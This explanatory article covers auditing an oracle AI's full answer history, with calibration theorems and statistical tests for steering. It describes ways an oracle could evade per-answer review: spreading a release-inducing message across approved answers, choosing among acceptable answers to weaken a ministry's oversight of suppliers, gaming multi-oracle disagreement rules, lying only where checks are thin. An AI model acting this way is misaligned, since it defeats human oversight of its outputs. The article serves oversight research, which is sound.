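# Auditing an oracle AI's whole answer history, and the limits of doing so

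## How acceptable answers can add up to harm

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. AI safety researchers have discussed the design for well over a decade as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act on its own. Its attraction is that people decide whether to act on each answer, and can refuse one that looks wrong or dangerous.

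That protection works one answer at a time. An answer is acceptable if a competent reviewer, seeing it alone, would pass it as correct, useful and harmless. A single-answer check reviews each answer this way. But over months of use the answers build up into an answer history, the full ordered record of questions and answers, which can have effects that no one answer has. A harmful combination is a set or sequence of answers that does harm together although each answer is acceptable alone. By definition, a single-answer check passes every answer in such a combination. To find one, reviewers need a sequence-level audit, which examines all or large parts of the answer history. They can search the history for contradictions, for choices that look too regular, and for slow movement in one direction. This is hard because combinations of answers multiply far faster than anyone can review them, and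 reviewers do not know in advance which combinations do harm.

People already consult language models in a similar way, although many of these models can now do much more than answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) classified about 140,000 messages that 52 participants donated from their chat histories. They found that the share of requests asking the model to interpret, judge, decide or write on the user's behalf rose between December 2022 and August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most.

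The worry about series of answers goes back to early work on oracles. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an AI that only answers questions. One was to restrict its output. An AI that can send back only a word or a number manipulates people more slowly than one that converses freely, but every further answer is another chance to pass a message. Having experts check the output for hidden messages makes such messages harder to send but not impossible. These two weaknesses compound over many answers, because a length limit applies to each answer rather than to the total, and an expert who reads one answer at a time sees only a fragment of any message spread over fifty.

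### Safe answers and unsafe pairs

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) stated the problem precisely. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it earns its highest possible reward by escaping confinement, and at least one possible output would lead people to release it. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, may answer only from a list $L$ from which the designers have removed every output that could lead to release. For instance, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

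Vetting $L$ covers single answers, but two safe answers may not be safe as a pair, which is an element of $L \times L$. Suppose the designers trust any message of 5 bits, where a bit is one choice between two options. Then $L$ has $2^5 = 32$ entries. To ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, they might build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Together the oracles can produce any of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ ten-bit messages, but the designers have vetted only the 32 five-bit strings. One of the ten-bit messages could persuade its readers to release the oracles even though both its halves are on the safe list.

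Whether the oracles would send that message depends on when they receive their rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the designers can check the first half of the answer, reward the oracle that gave it, and shut it down before starting the other oracle. But if nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second half arrives, both rewards are still undecided while people read the whole message, so each oracle gains by supplying its half of the dangerous message.

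The same goes for one oracle that answers many questions, since an oracle with a reward spread over several answers resembles several oracles with one answer each. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require an episodic reward: the oracle maximises only what its next answer earns, and the state of the world many questions later counts for nothing. In their stock-market example, $L$ is a list of companies and the oracle names the one whose shares will do best over the coming week. When the week is over, the designers rank all $|L|$ companies by performance and pay

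$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the company the oracle named. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the episode closes. An oracle that maximises $R$ has no use for an answer that pays off in week thirty. It may still have a use for influence within the week, because investors who read the answer may buy the shares and push up the price. So the condition blocks plans that run across answers, and leaves untouched whatever each answer does to its own score.

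One reader of Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* asked whether this condition simply assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle episodically as well. Another commenter suggested that a gap might remain, because an oracle could reason that other oracles in its position think as it does. If it gives an answer that promotes release, this is evidence that earlier oracles did the same, and that one of them is already free and about to free the rest. The oracle's estimate of its own chance of release within the episode then rises, even though the oracles exchange no messages and it has no interest in the long term. This reasoning is rather exotic, but an arbitrarily intelligent oracle might well be capable of it.

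### A ministry with 1,000 questions

Over a long history, an oracle has many chances to choose between acceptable answers. Suppose a transport ministry asks its oracle adviser 1,000 questions in a year, about four each working day, on budgets, staffing, contracts, forecasts and draft regulations. Each question has exactly two acceptable answers, and the ministry's reviewers read and approve every answer the oracle gives.

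If question $i$ has $k_i$ acceptable answers, the room for choice in the whole history is

$$\sum_i \log_2 k_i \text{ bits.}$$

If each of 1,000 questions has two acceptable answers, the oracle's choices between them can carry 1,000 bits. There are then $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, different histories that would all pass a check of each answer on its own. At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is 125 characters of text, enough for a sentence of about twenty words. If the designers trusted no message longer than 5 bits, the ministry would exceed their limit with its sixth question. These figures count only the choice between acceptable answers, not the length of the answers.

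The ministry's oracle also does not meet the condition that made the two-oracle arrangement safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that break down into small parts, each of which people can verify before going on to the next. The ministry cannot wait to learn whether a staffing decision was right before it asks about a contract, because the decision's effects take years to show. By then, the answers to several thousand other questions have also influenced those effects.

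Selection, meaning the choice among several acceptable answers for a purpose other than answering the question well, is probably a greater danger than a hidden sentence, and it can cause harm without any hidden text. Say the ministry asks in March whether to keep its traffic-modelling team or buy the work in, in June which of two equally good bidders should get a contract, and in October whether to inspect that contractor every year or every three years. The oracle could defensibly recommend buying in the modelling, choosing the bidder who already does it, and inspecting every three years. Together, these answers leave the ministry with one supplier, few inspections and no staff able to check the supplier's figures. An oracle could produce this result by following a one-line rule, such as "prefer whatever leaves the ministry less able to check", so steering does not require an elaborate plan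 even though the room for choice is huge. Chance can also produce it. If an oracle with no purpose gave each acceptable answer half the time, one history in eight would contain these three.

Two acceptable answers per question is a simplification, and for an adviser that writes in prose it is likely a low figure. The order in which an answer presents the options, the risks it mentions and the strength of its wording can all vary without making it unacceptable. Even a question that asks for a single number can leave a choice. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. A bleak forecast drives away money and effort, and a confident one attracts them. A forecast $p$ is self-consistent if it still holds once people have heard it:

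$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{the oracle announces } p) = p.$$

In Heitzig's story, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation, although 0.8 does so only precariously. Any of them would be correct if announced, so checking forecasts against outcomes could not show that the oracle chose wrongly, yet its choice helps decide whether the company survives. Heitzig regards the rule for choosing as discretion that a capable system could learn to use to bring about outcomes it favours. He proposes taking that choice away from the oracle, though its forecasts would still influence outcomes. A ministry that publishes traffic or cost forecasts is often in the founder's position.

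Random verification and comparison of several oracles can catch wrong answers. In the ministry's history there may be none to catch.

### Would an oracle have a motive to steer?

An oracle's freedom to choose among acceptable answers does no harm unless something steers its choices, and researchers disagree about whether a well-trained oracle would have any reason to steer them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that developers can train a predictor that has no such reason. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. They call the predictor "disinterested" because nothing in its training rewards, ranks or selects it by what happens in the world after people read its predictions. It can learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but those consequences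 never become a training signal in the same run.

Their safety argument starts from the observation that serious harm usually takes coordination. In their design the predictor also estimates the danger of releasing each answer, and a filter withholds answers whose estimate is too high. A predictor that steered towards disaster would have to underestimate the danger again and again, across many queries, in a mutually consistent way. Bengio and colleagues argue that among untrained predictors with the same training loss (the score for how far their outputs are from the target) very few make errors in such a pattern, and that training without any signal about consequences has no reason to seek those few out. They then prove a bound:

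$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues give structural reasons for this claim, but they acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice and that they have not shown that $R$ is small in specific scenarios.

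They illustrate the rarity with a filter for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They call the figure illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. The errors of a predictor with a goal would not be independent, because it would make all 10,000 for the same reason. They answer that predictors with such goals are also rare at each level of loss, whatever mechanism produces the errors.

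Others think an AI could acquire a motive anyway. A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome, but it loses this property when the forecast does affect it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how a model could exploit this without anyone training it to influence outcomes. If it has learned to search over possible predictions and pick by expected score, it will favour those that help to make themselves true. An earlier paper on the Scientist AI programme, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warns that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a Scientist AI would be hard to train without human-written data, and that a model trained on such data can play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues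 propose to label most of that text as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor treats the goals expressed in it as evidence to explain. They specify what the labelling must achieve but have not built it. Some experimental evidence also suggests that a motive can survive training that does not reward it. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues gave a model a long-run goal and found that it kept acting on the goal when unmonitored, while a control without the implanted traits mostly showed no such pattern.

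Whether Bengio and colleagues' argument can reassure the ministry depends largely on how the developers trained its oracle. Many of today's language models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Bengio and colleagues themselves name this as a source of pressure towards steering, so their argument is no reassurance about those models. It also fits the ministry's case imperfectly. Training penalises a predictor for departing from the correct probability, but the ministry's oracle picks between two answers that reviewers rate equally, and a reward based on those ratings cannot discourage a preference for one of them. An episodic reward also neither encourages nor discourages such a preference.

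Harm can also accumulate without any motive, and the two camps disagree less about this than they seem to. The filter in Bengio and colleagues' design checks one release at a time, and they accept that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could in principle add up to a larger effect. They therefore need a separate condition on the whole course of deployment, which somebody must check or assume. Suppose each answer raises the odds of some disaster by one per cent, too little to look alarming on its own. If the effects multiply, 1,000 answers raise the odds by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so odds of one in a billion become roughly one in 48,000.

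*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues more broadly that such build-up deserves attention even when nobody intends it. It is a position paper that proposes mechanisms to investigate but does not measure harm. In one of its examples, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted, and gets a sympathetic, plausible reply each time. In another, an institution relies on similar recommendations in case after case until a slight bias becomes its practice. Earlier replies can also shape later questions, so the ministry's 1,000 questions were not fixed in advance. If the ministry had kept its modelling team, it would have asked different questions in October.

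Li and colleagues hold that checks on outputs and studies of long-run use establish different properties, and that neither can replace the other. An answer history falls between the two. It records all the answers the ministry received, but not how officials understood them, what other advisers told those officials, or which events outside the exchange made them act.

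## Checking answers against one another and against outcomes

When an oracle tells a ministry that a tunnel has a 40% chance of opening on schedule, reviewers can't tell that day whether 40% is right, but they can compare the figure with the oracle's other answers, and later with what happened. Both comparisons catch errors, and neither requires a reviewer who knows more than the oracle.

### Contradictions and the sure loss

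Probabilities for related events limit one another. Under the negation rule, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Under the conjunction rule, two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The conditional rule ties three figures together:

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. Suppose the oracle gives the tunnel an 80% chance of completion by June, and gives the port behind it a 75% chance of opening this year if the tunnel is complete. Together these imply a 60% chance of both. If the oracle answers 45% when an official asks about both directly, at least one of the three figures is wrong, whatever happens to the tunnel and the port.

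The classic way to show why this matters is to treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and to suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that lose the forecaster money whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them.

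In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It put the chance of a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the third figure should have been 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on a range is priced at the model's probability and pays 1 if the return lands in that range. A bettor can buy a ticket on each narrow range for 0.7833 in total and sell a ticket on the wide range for 0.8167. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1 on one of the narrow tickets and pays 1 on the wide one. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor gains 0.0334, or about 0.0111 per ticket.

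Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a general measure. For stated probabilities $p_i$, they compute the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of stake:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, negative for a sale, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The result also measures how inconsistent the answers are, because it equals the smallest adjustment that would make them consistent. In the stock example, raising both narrow figures by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the three agree. An auditor can run the calculation without knowing what actually happened, so it works on forecasts for 2040.

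A forecast from March and another from October may differ because news arrived in between, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. An auditor gets cleaner evidence by asking the oracle related questions on the same day in separate sessions. Wording also matters, because if rewording a question changes the answer, there is no single probability for the other rules to constrain. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the beliefs of language-model agents, treats it as a precondition that two descriptions of one event get the same probability.

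### What consistency checks have found in language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could find mistakes in a system that outperforms them. They wrote rules for how the true answers to related questions must relate to one another. If a system's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, even when nobody knows the true answers. They tested four rules on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

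| Rule | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A record sprint time, for instance, cannot get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on the paraphrase test. The stronger model did better on every rule, but only slightly on the hardest one.

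Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Yet the program's evaluation shifted by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in only 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. An evolutionary search for positions that maximised the disagreement between evaluations found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. An auditor of a very capable oracle would therefore probably have to search for contradictions, since the questions officials happen to ask may expose few of them.

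A follow-up by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules and measured violations of all of them in one unit, the profit a trader could guarantee against a particular kind of automated market. For a question and its negation with forecasts $a$ and $b$, the violation is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for a question and its negation score about 0.01, the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057, because an error of that size matters more near certainty. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model in 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions.

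Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Across the forecasters they tried, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For violations of the negation rule, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so the negation check was no guide to accuracy on the news questions. They note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

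A forecaster can easily be consistent without knowing anything. One who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules, it improved on those rules but did not reliably improve on others or become more accurate.

More recent results depend heavily on how demanding the check is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple rules, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Andrews and Sarkar used a harder test, asking every question in a separate session, and found that all 15 models were incoherent to some degree. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Incoherence was worse on questions that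 linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. More coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although the models differed by a factor of about 100 in coherence and only about a tenth in Brier score.

These results make a contradiction in an answer history weak evidence of steering. Ordinary models often contradict themselves for no purpose, so a contradiction that an auditor finds is most likely noise.

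Developers are also learning to remove contradictions, with mixed results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced its guaranteed-profit violations by 15% overall but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success with a second model that repairs the first one's answers. For each question, they generated a cluster of related ones, ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on all of them, and trained a smaller model to read the forecasts together with their reasoning and revise them. Violations fell by 82–90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%.

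Their comparisons are more useful to an auditor than the headline figure. Simply moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model doing the same repair also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. A perfectly consistent record can therefore come from a forecaster that has become less accurate. Such a repair also erases the contradictions an audit would look for, so an auditor would want the history to keep the original answers and the reasoning as well as the repaired answers.

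Yuan and colleagues' method handles only three kinds of logical relation, and someone has to supply the relations in advance. The researchers can't apply it to large sets of forecasts because of the cost, and the number of possible cross-checks grows much faster than the answer history.

### Checking a random sample against the truth

A consistency check can show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Verification can identify the wrong answer, but it requires finding out the truth independently. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom included verifying randomly chosen answers among their precautions for oracles. Random choice matters because an oracle that knew which answers people would check could be honest on those and careless or deceptive on the rest.

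Suppose checkers verify 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no error. If the oracle's true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

So the checkers can say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3%. In general, if $n$ checks find no errors, the limit is about $3/n$.

That result is strong evidence against widespread error, but the oracle could still have told a few well-placed lies. If several ministries together ask 100,000 questions, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 false answers. If the oracle lies on only ten of the 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including any of those lies. The checkers would have to verify about 26,000 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

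Random checks may deter an oracle from lying even though they would probably miss any given lie. If people check one answer in a hundred, and the penalty for a caught lie is more than 99 times the gain from an undetected one, the oracle will lose more than it gains by lying, on average. But this works only if the oracle cares about the penalty and can still be penalized when the checkers finish.

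The larger difficulty is that some answers are much easier to verify than others. People can recompute a budget total, but they cannot easily establish whether a regulation will reduce accidents over ten years, which is the kind of question they wanted an oracle to answer. If checkers sample only verifiable questions, the 0.3% limit applies only to those. An oracle that can tell which questions are verifiable could be scrupulous only when answering them. Checkers can partly address this by devoting substantial resources to a few hard questions, or by asking questions whose answers they have already established privately.

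### Asking several oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered putting the same question to several different oracles. The idea is that there are many ways to be wrong, so oracles that cannot communicate should seldom agree on the same falsehood. Different designs help only to the extent that they lead to different errors. Suppose two oracles each err on 5% of questions, independently, and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. They then give the same wrong answer on $0.05 \times 0.05 / 10$, or 0.025%, of questions. If instead half of each oracle's errors come from a shared flaw, such as a mistake in their shared training data, they agree on a wrong answer about 2.5% of the time, which is about a hundred times as often.

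The right response is less obvious when the oracles disagree. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that discarding every question on which they differ, and acting only on the rest, gives an oracle influence, because it can get a question thrown out by giving a different answer from the others. Suppose the ministry's oracle expects the others to recommend more frequent inspections of a contractor. Without persuading anyone that inspections are a waste of money, it can give a different answer, so that the ministry drops the question and the old inspection schedule stays in place.

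The rule works even worse when a question has several acceptable answers. Two honest oracles that each pick at random between two equally good answers will disagree half the time, so the ministry would discard about 500 of its 1,000 questions even though neither oracle had made a mistake. It would do better to have officials investigate each dispute and decide the question themselves. It should also record which oracle disputed which answer, because an oracle whose objections always protect the same supplier deserves closer scrutiny.

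### Does accuracy make deception costly?

So far the auditor has looked for falsehoods in answers already given. Bengio and colleagues hope that training can make coordinated falsehood unlikely from the start. In their account of Scientist AI, the predictor discussed earlier, the constraints that ensure accuracy also make coordinated deception difficult.

The training loss penalises departures from the honest probability, and it must also give real weight to questions about possible harm. The system must support its answers with explanatory statements in plain language, and the predictor gives each statement its own probability. A false assurance that some action is safe therefore needs a supporting chain of statements that agrees with the data, with paraphrases of itself, and with whatever follows from it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor which steers towards disaster would generally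 conflict with at least one of these constraints.

They add a geometric argument about how rare such predictors are. Picture all the ways in which a predictor could err as directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, and suppose that harm needs errors in $m$ particular dimensions. If errors of a given total size point in random directions, the harmful dimensions contain on average a share $m/d$ of the squared error. The chance that they contain a larger share $v$ is at most

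$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for harm, the average share is 1%, and the chance of a share of 2% or more is below $10^{-849}$. But Bengio and colleagues point out that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, where many more predictors have the same loss.

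Calling a predictor that sometimes lies "costly" mainly means that such predictors are rare, because the training loss alone cannot be relied on to eliminate them. Suppose training averages squared error over a billion equally weighted questions, and a predictor gives false assurances on 10,000 of them, with a squared error of 0.25 each. These raise its average loss by 2.5 millionths, far less than the loss from ordinary mistakes. Giving extra weight to questions about harm would increase that figure, but a small number of lies would probably still add little to the loss.

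The experiments on forecasters partly support the link between accuracy and consistency. More accurate models are usually more consistent, and Yuan and colleagues improved both together. But another forecaster became more consistent without becoming more accurate, and training for accuracy made a third worse at negation. None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive.

A coherent liar is also harder to catch than the argument may suggest. A predictor that draws its answers from one false picture of the world will automatically give answers that agree with each other. Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, a belief that is absurd but perfectly coherent. A false picture risks exposure only where there is evidence to check it against, and a careful liar would keep it false only where evidence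 is thin. Against such a liar, Bengio and colleagues again rely on the rarity claim, and they acknowledge that beliefs a network doesn't hold in verbal form might never appear in its explanations.

For readers who doubt the rarity claim, they offer a simpler argument as a fallback. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest probabilities, so guarded use of it is as safe as guarded use of those probabilities. This argument requires only that the predictor be accurate and that the separate condition on the whole course of deployment hold. They also propose testing the rarity claim by training many predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with nearly equal loss. The test could refute the claim by finding many, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

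### Calibration and the ignorant expert

When the outcomes of some forecasts are known, the ministry can score those forecasts. The usual first test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it announced.

Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of the ministry's contracts run late. One forecaster says 50% for every contract. Another correctly separates the riskier half from the rest, and says 90% for the first group and 10% for the second. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so the second is far more useful. The ministry learns this only if it has both forecasters to compare. An oracle could therefore protect one contractor by answering 50% for its contracts, while giving informative forecasts for most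 others, and still be perfectly calibrated.

A series of theorems shows that the difficulty goes beyond calibration. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster must randomise, because an opponent who knows a fixed method can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that the forecasts never match the frequencies. If the forecaster draws each forecast at random, and the rain cannot depend on the result of that draw, the opponent can no longer do this.

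In a simple version of the method, the forecaster keeps only a tally of errors for each figure it may announce, such as 0%, 10% or 20%. Suppose it has rained on four more "30%" days than expected and on two fewer "40%" days than expected. The forecaster now announces 30% with probability one third and 40% with probability two thirds. Rain would improve the 40% tally and worsen the 30% tally, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel in either case, so the errors grow more slowly than the number of days. The forecaster can always find either such a pair of neighbouring figures or a figure with no error, because rain cannot be too rare on "0%" days or too frequent on "100%" days.

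Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that no test in a broad class can expose the trick, however clever the test is. Suppose a test looks at a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster with no knowledge can then randomise its forecasts so that it also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens.

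The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who tries to pass, and nature, whose role is to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knows the random process nature uses to produce outcomes, the forecaster can announce the true probabilities and, by assumption, pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that in this game the forecaster can do as well by randomising, without knowing nature's process. So a forecaster who knows the test has a single random strategy that passes 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes.

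Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to records without a fixed end in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008). A test is future-independent if its verdict at any date uses only the forecasts made up to that date. They proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test that reliably passes an informed one. Some tests exist that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they must use predictions that depend on events that have not yet happened when the test rejects the forecaster. An auditor who collects only next week's forecast each week cannot run such a test. Asking the oracle in January what it would forecast under many possible courses of the year would at least record the kind of prediction these tests need.

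These theorems concern a forecaster who knows nothing, but they are also relevant to the worry that a capable oracle knows a lot and holds some of it back. If a good record does not prove that a forecaster has knowledge, it cannot prove that an oracle used the knowledge it has. However, the theorems rest on demanding assumptions: the forecaster knows the test in advance, outcomes may follow any probabilities, and the outcome does not depend on the forecaster's random draw. The last assumption fails when the ministry publishes a traffic forecast and drivers react to it.

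Other theorists found ways around the result. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein tested two forecasters against each other. After each outcome, their test compares the probabilities the two had given it. Suppose one forecaster always says 90% or 10%, the other always says 50%, and the outcome the first considers more likely happens 18 times in 20. The first then gave the whole sequence about 1,600 times the probability that the second did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, a test of this kind will very probably identify that forecaster within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts were close to the truth on all but a limited number of occasions. An ignorant forecaster can't fool the test with a random strategy, because the forecaster also has to match an informed rival.

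This gives the ministry a better reason to use several oracles than counting how often they agree. An oracle that answers 50% about a favoured contractor will score worse than one that reports what it knows. The method needs at least one oracle that does so, because if they all withhold what they know on the same subjects, none will score worse than the others.

Sandroni's theorem shows that a successful random strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that is quick to run, and that an ignorant forecaster can fool in every case only by solving problems thought to be computationally intractable. This result is more reassuring about human charlatans than about a very capable oracle, which may have far more computing power than its auditors. Plain calibration gives no such protection, since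 the tally method takes only a few steps of arithmetic per forecast.

### Accurate, consistent and still steering

Even a perfect test for knowledge and honesty would not detect selection. Bengio and colleagues describe a process that illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast influences it. If the forecast gives a move up any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 50 by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 50 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the number would rise by half a point per step on average and reach 50 after about 100 steps. The forecasts would always satisfy the negation rule. They would also be perfectly calibrated, since the number would rise 75% of the time when the predictor said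 75%.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for predictions with several self-fulfilling values. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such steering by requiring the training process to treat equally likely futures symmetrically. In this example, any pull towards 50 would then require an equal pull towards −50, but a pull towards zero would still be possible. Bengio and colleagues also say that the requirement is hard to test by questioning the finished system.

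An oracle could produce the ministry's history without making self-fulfilling forecasts. The three answers that left the ministry with a single supplier do not contradict one another, and a second oracle that gave different answers would be no more correct. In its summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* says that an honest predictor "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." An oracle can meet that standard on every question and still steer the ministry by choosing which truths to tell and which of two good options to recommend. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the oracle's choices with those that an oracle without a purpose would make.

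## Testing whether the choice among acceptable answers is neutral

Any oracle has to pick one of the acceptable answers, so a single choice reveals almost nothing about its purpose. Over hundreds of questions, however, an oracle that isn't choosing answers to serve a purpose of its own should favour a given contractor or policy no more often than chance and merit would predict. An auditor can test this statistically.

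### Adding up the evidence

The auditor starts from a suspicion, for example that the transport ministry's oracle prefers answers that leave the ministry less able to check its suppliers. The test then has four steps.

1. List the acceptable answers to each question.
2. State how often an oracle that was not selecting would give each of them. These frequencies are the reference distribution.
3. Label the answer that would serve the suspected aim, if there is one. The person who does this should not know which answer the oracle gave.
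4. Compare the oracle's actual choices with the reference distribution, and add up the evidence over the whole history.

The amount by which the frequency of an answer departs from the reference distribution is its tilt.

For the last step, write $q_i(a)$ for the reference probability of answer $a$ to question $i$, and $p_i(a)$ for the probability that an oracle with the suspected aim would give that answer. If the oracle gave answer $a_i$, this multiplies the odds that it has the aim by $p_i(a_i)/q_i(a_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the evidence in the whole history is

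$$E = \sum_i \ln \frac{p_i(a_i)}{q_i(a_i)}.$$

Evidence is measured in nats. A total of $x$ nats multiplies the odds by $e^x$, so 1 nat multiplies them by about 2.7 and 4.6 nats by about 100.

Suppose that 400 of the ministry's 1,000 questions have two equally likely answers, one of which would weaken its ability to check suppliers. The auditor suspects the oracle of choosing that answer 60% of the time, and finds that it did so 240 times. Each of those choices adds $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$ nats of evidence for steering, and each of the other 160 subtracts $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$. The total is 8.05 nats, which multiplies the odds of steering by about 3,100. An auditor who had put those odds at 1 to 1,000 should now put them at about 3 to 1. The remaining 600 questions add no evidence, because an oracle with this aim would answer them like any other oracle.

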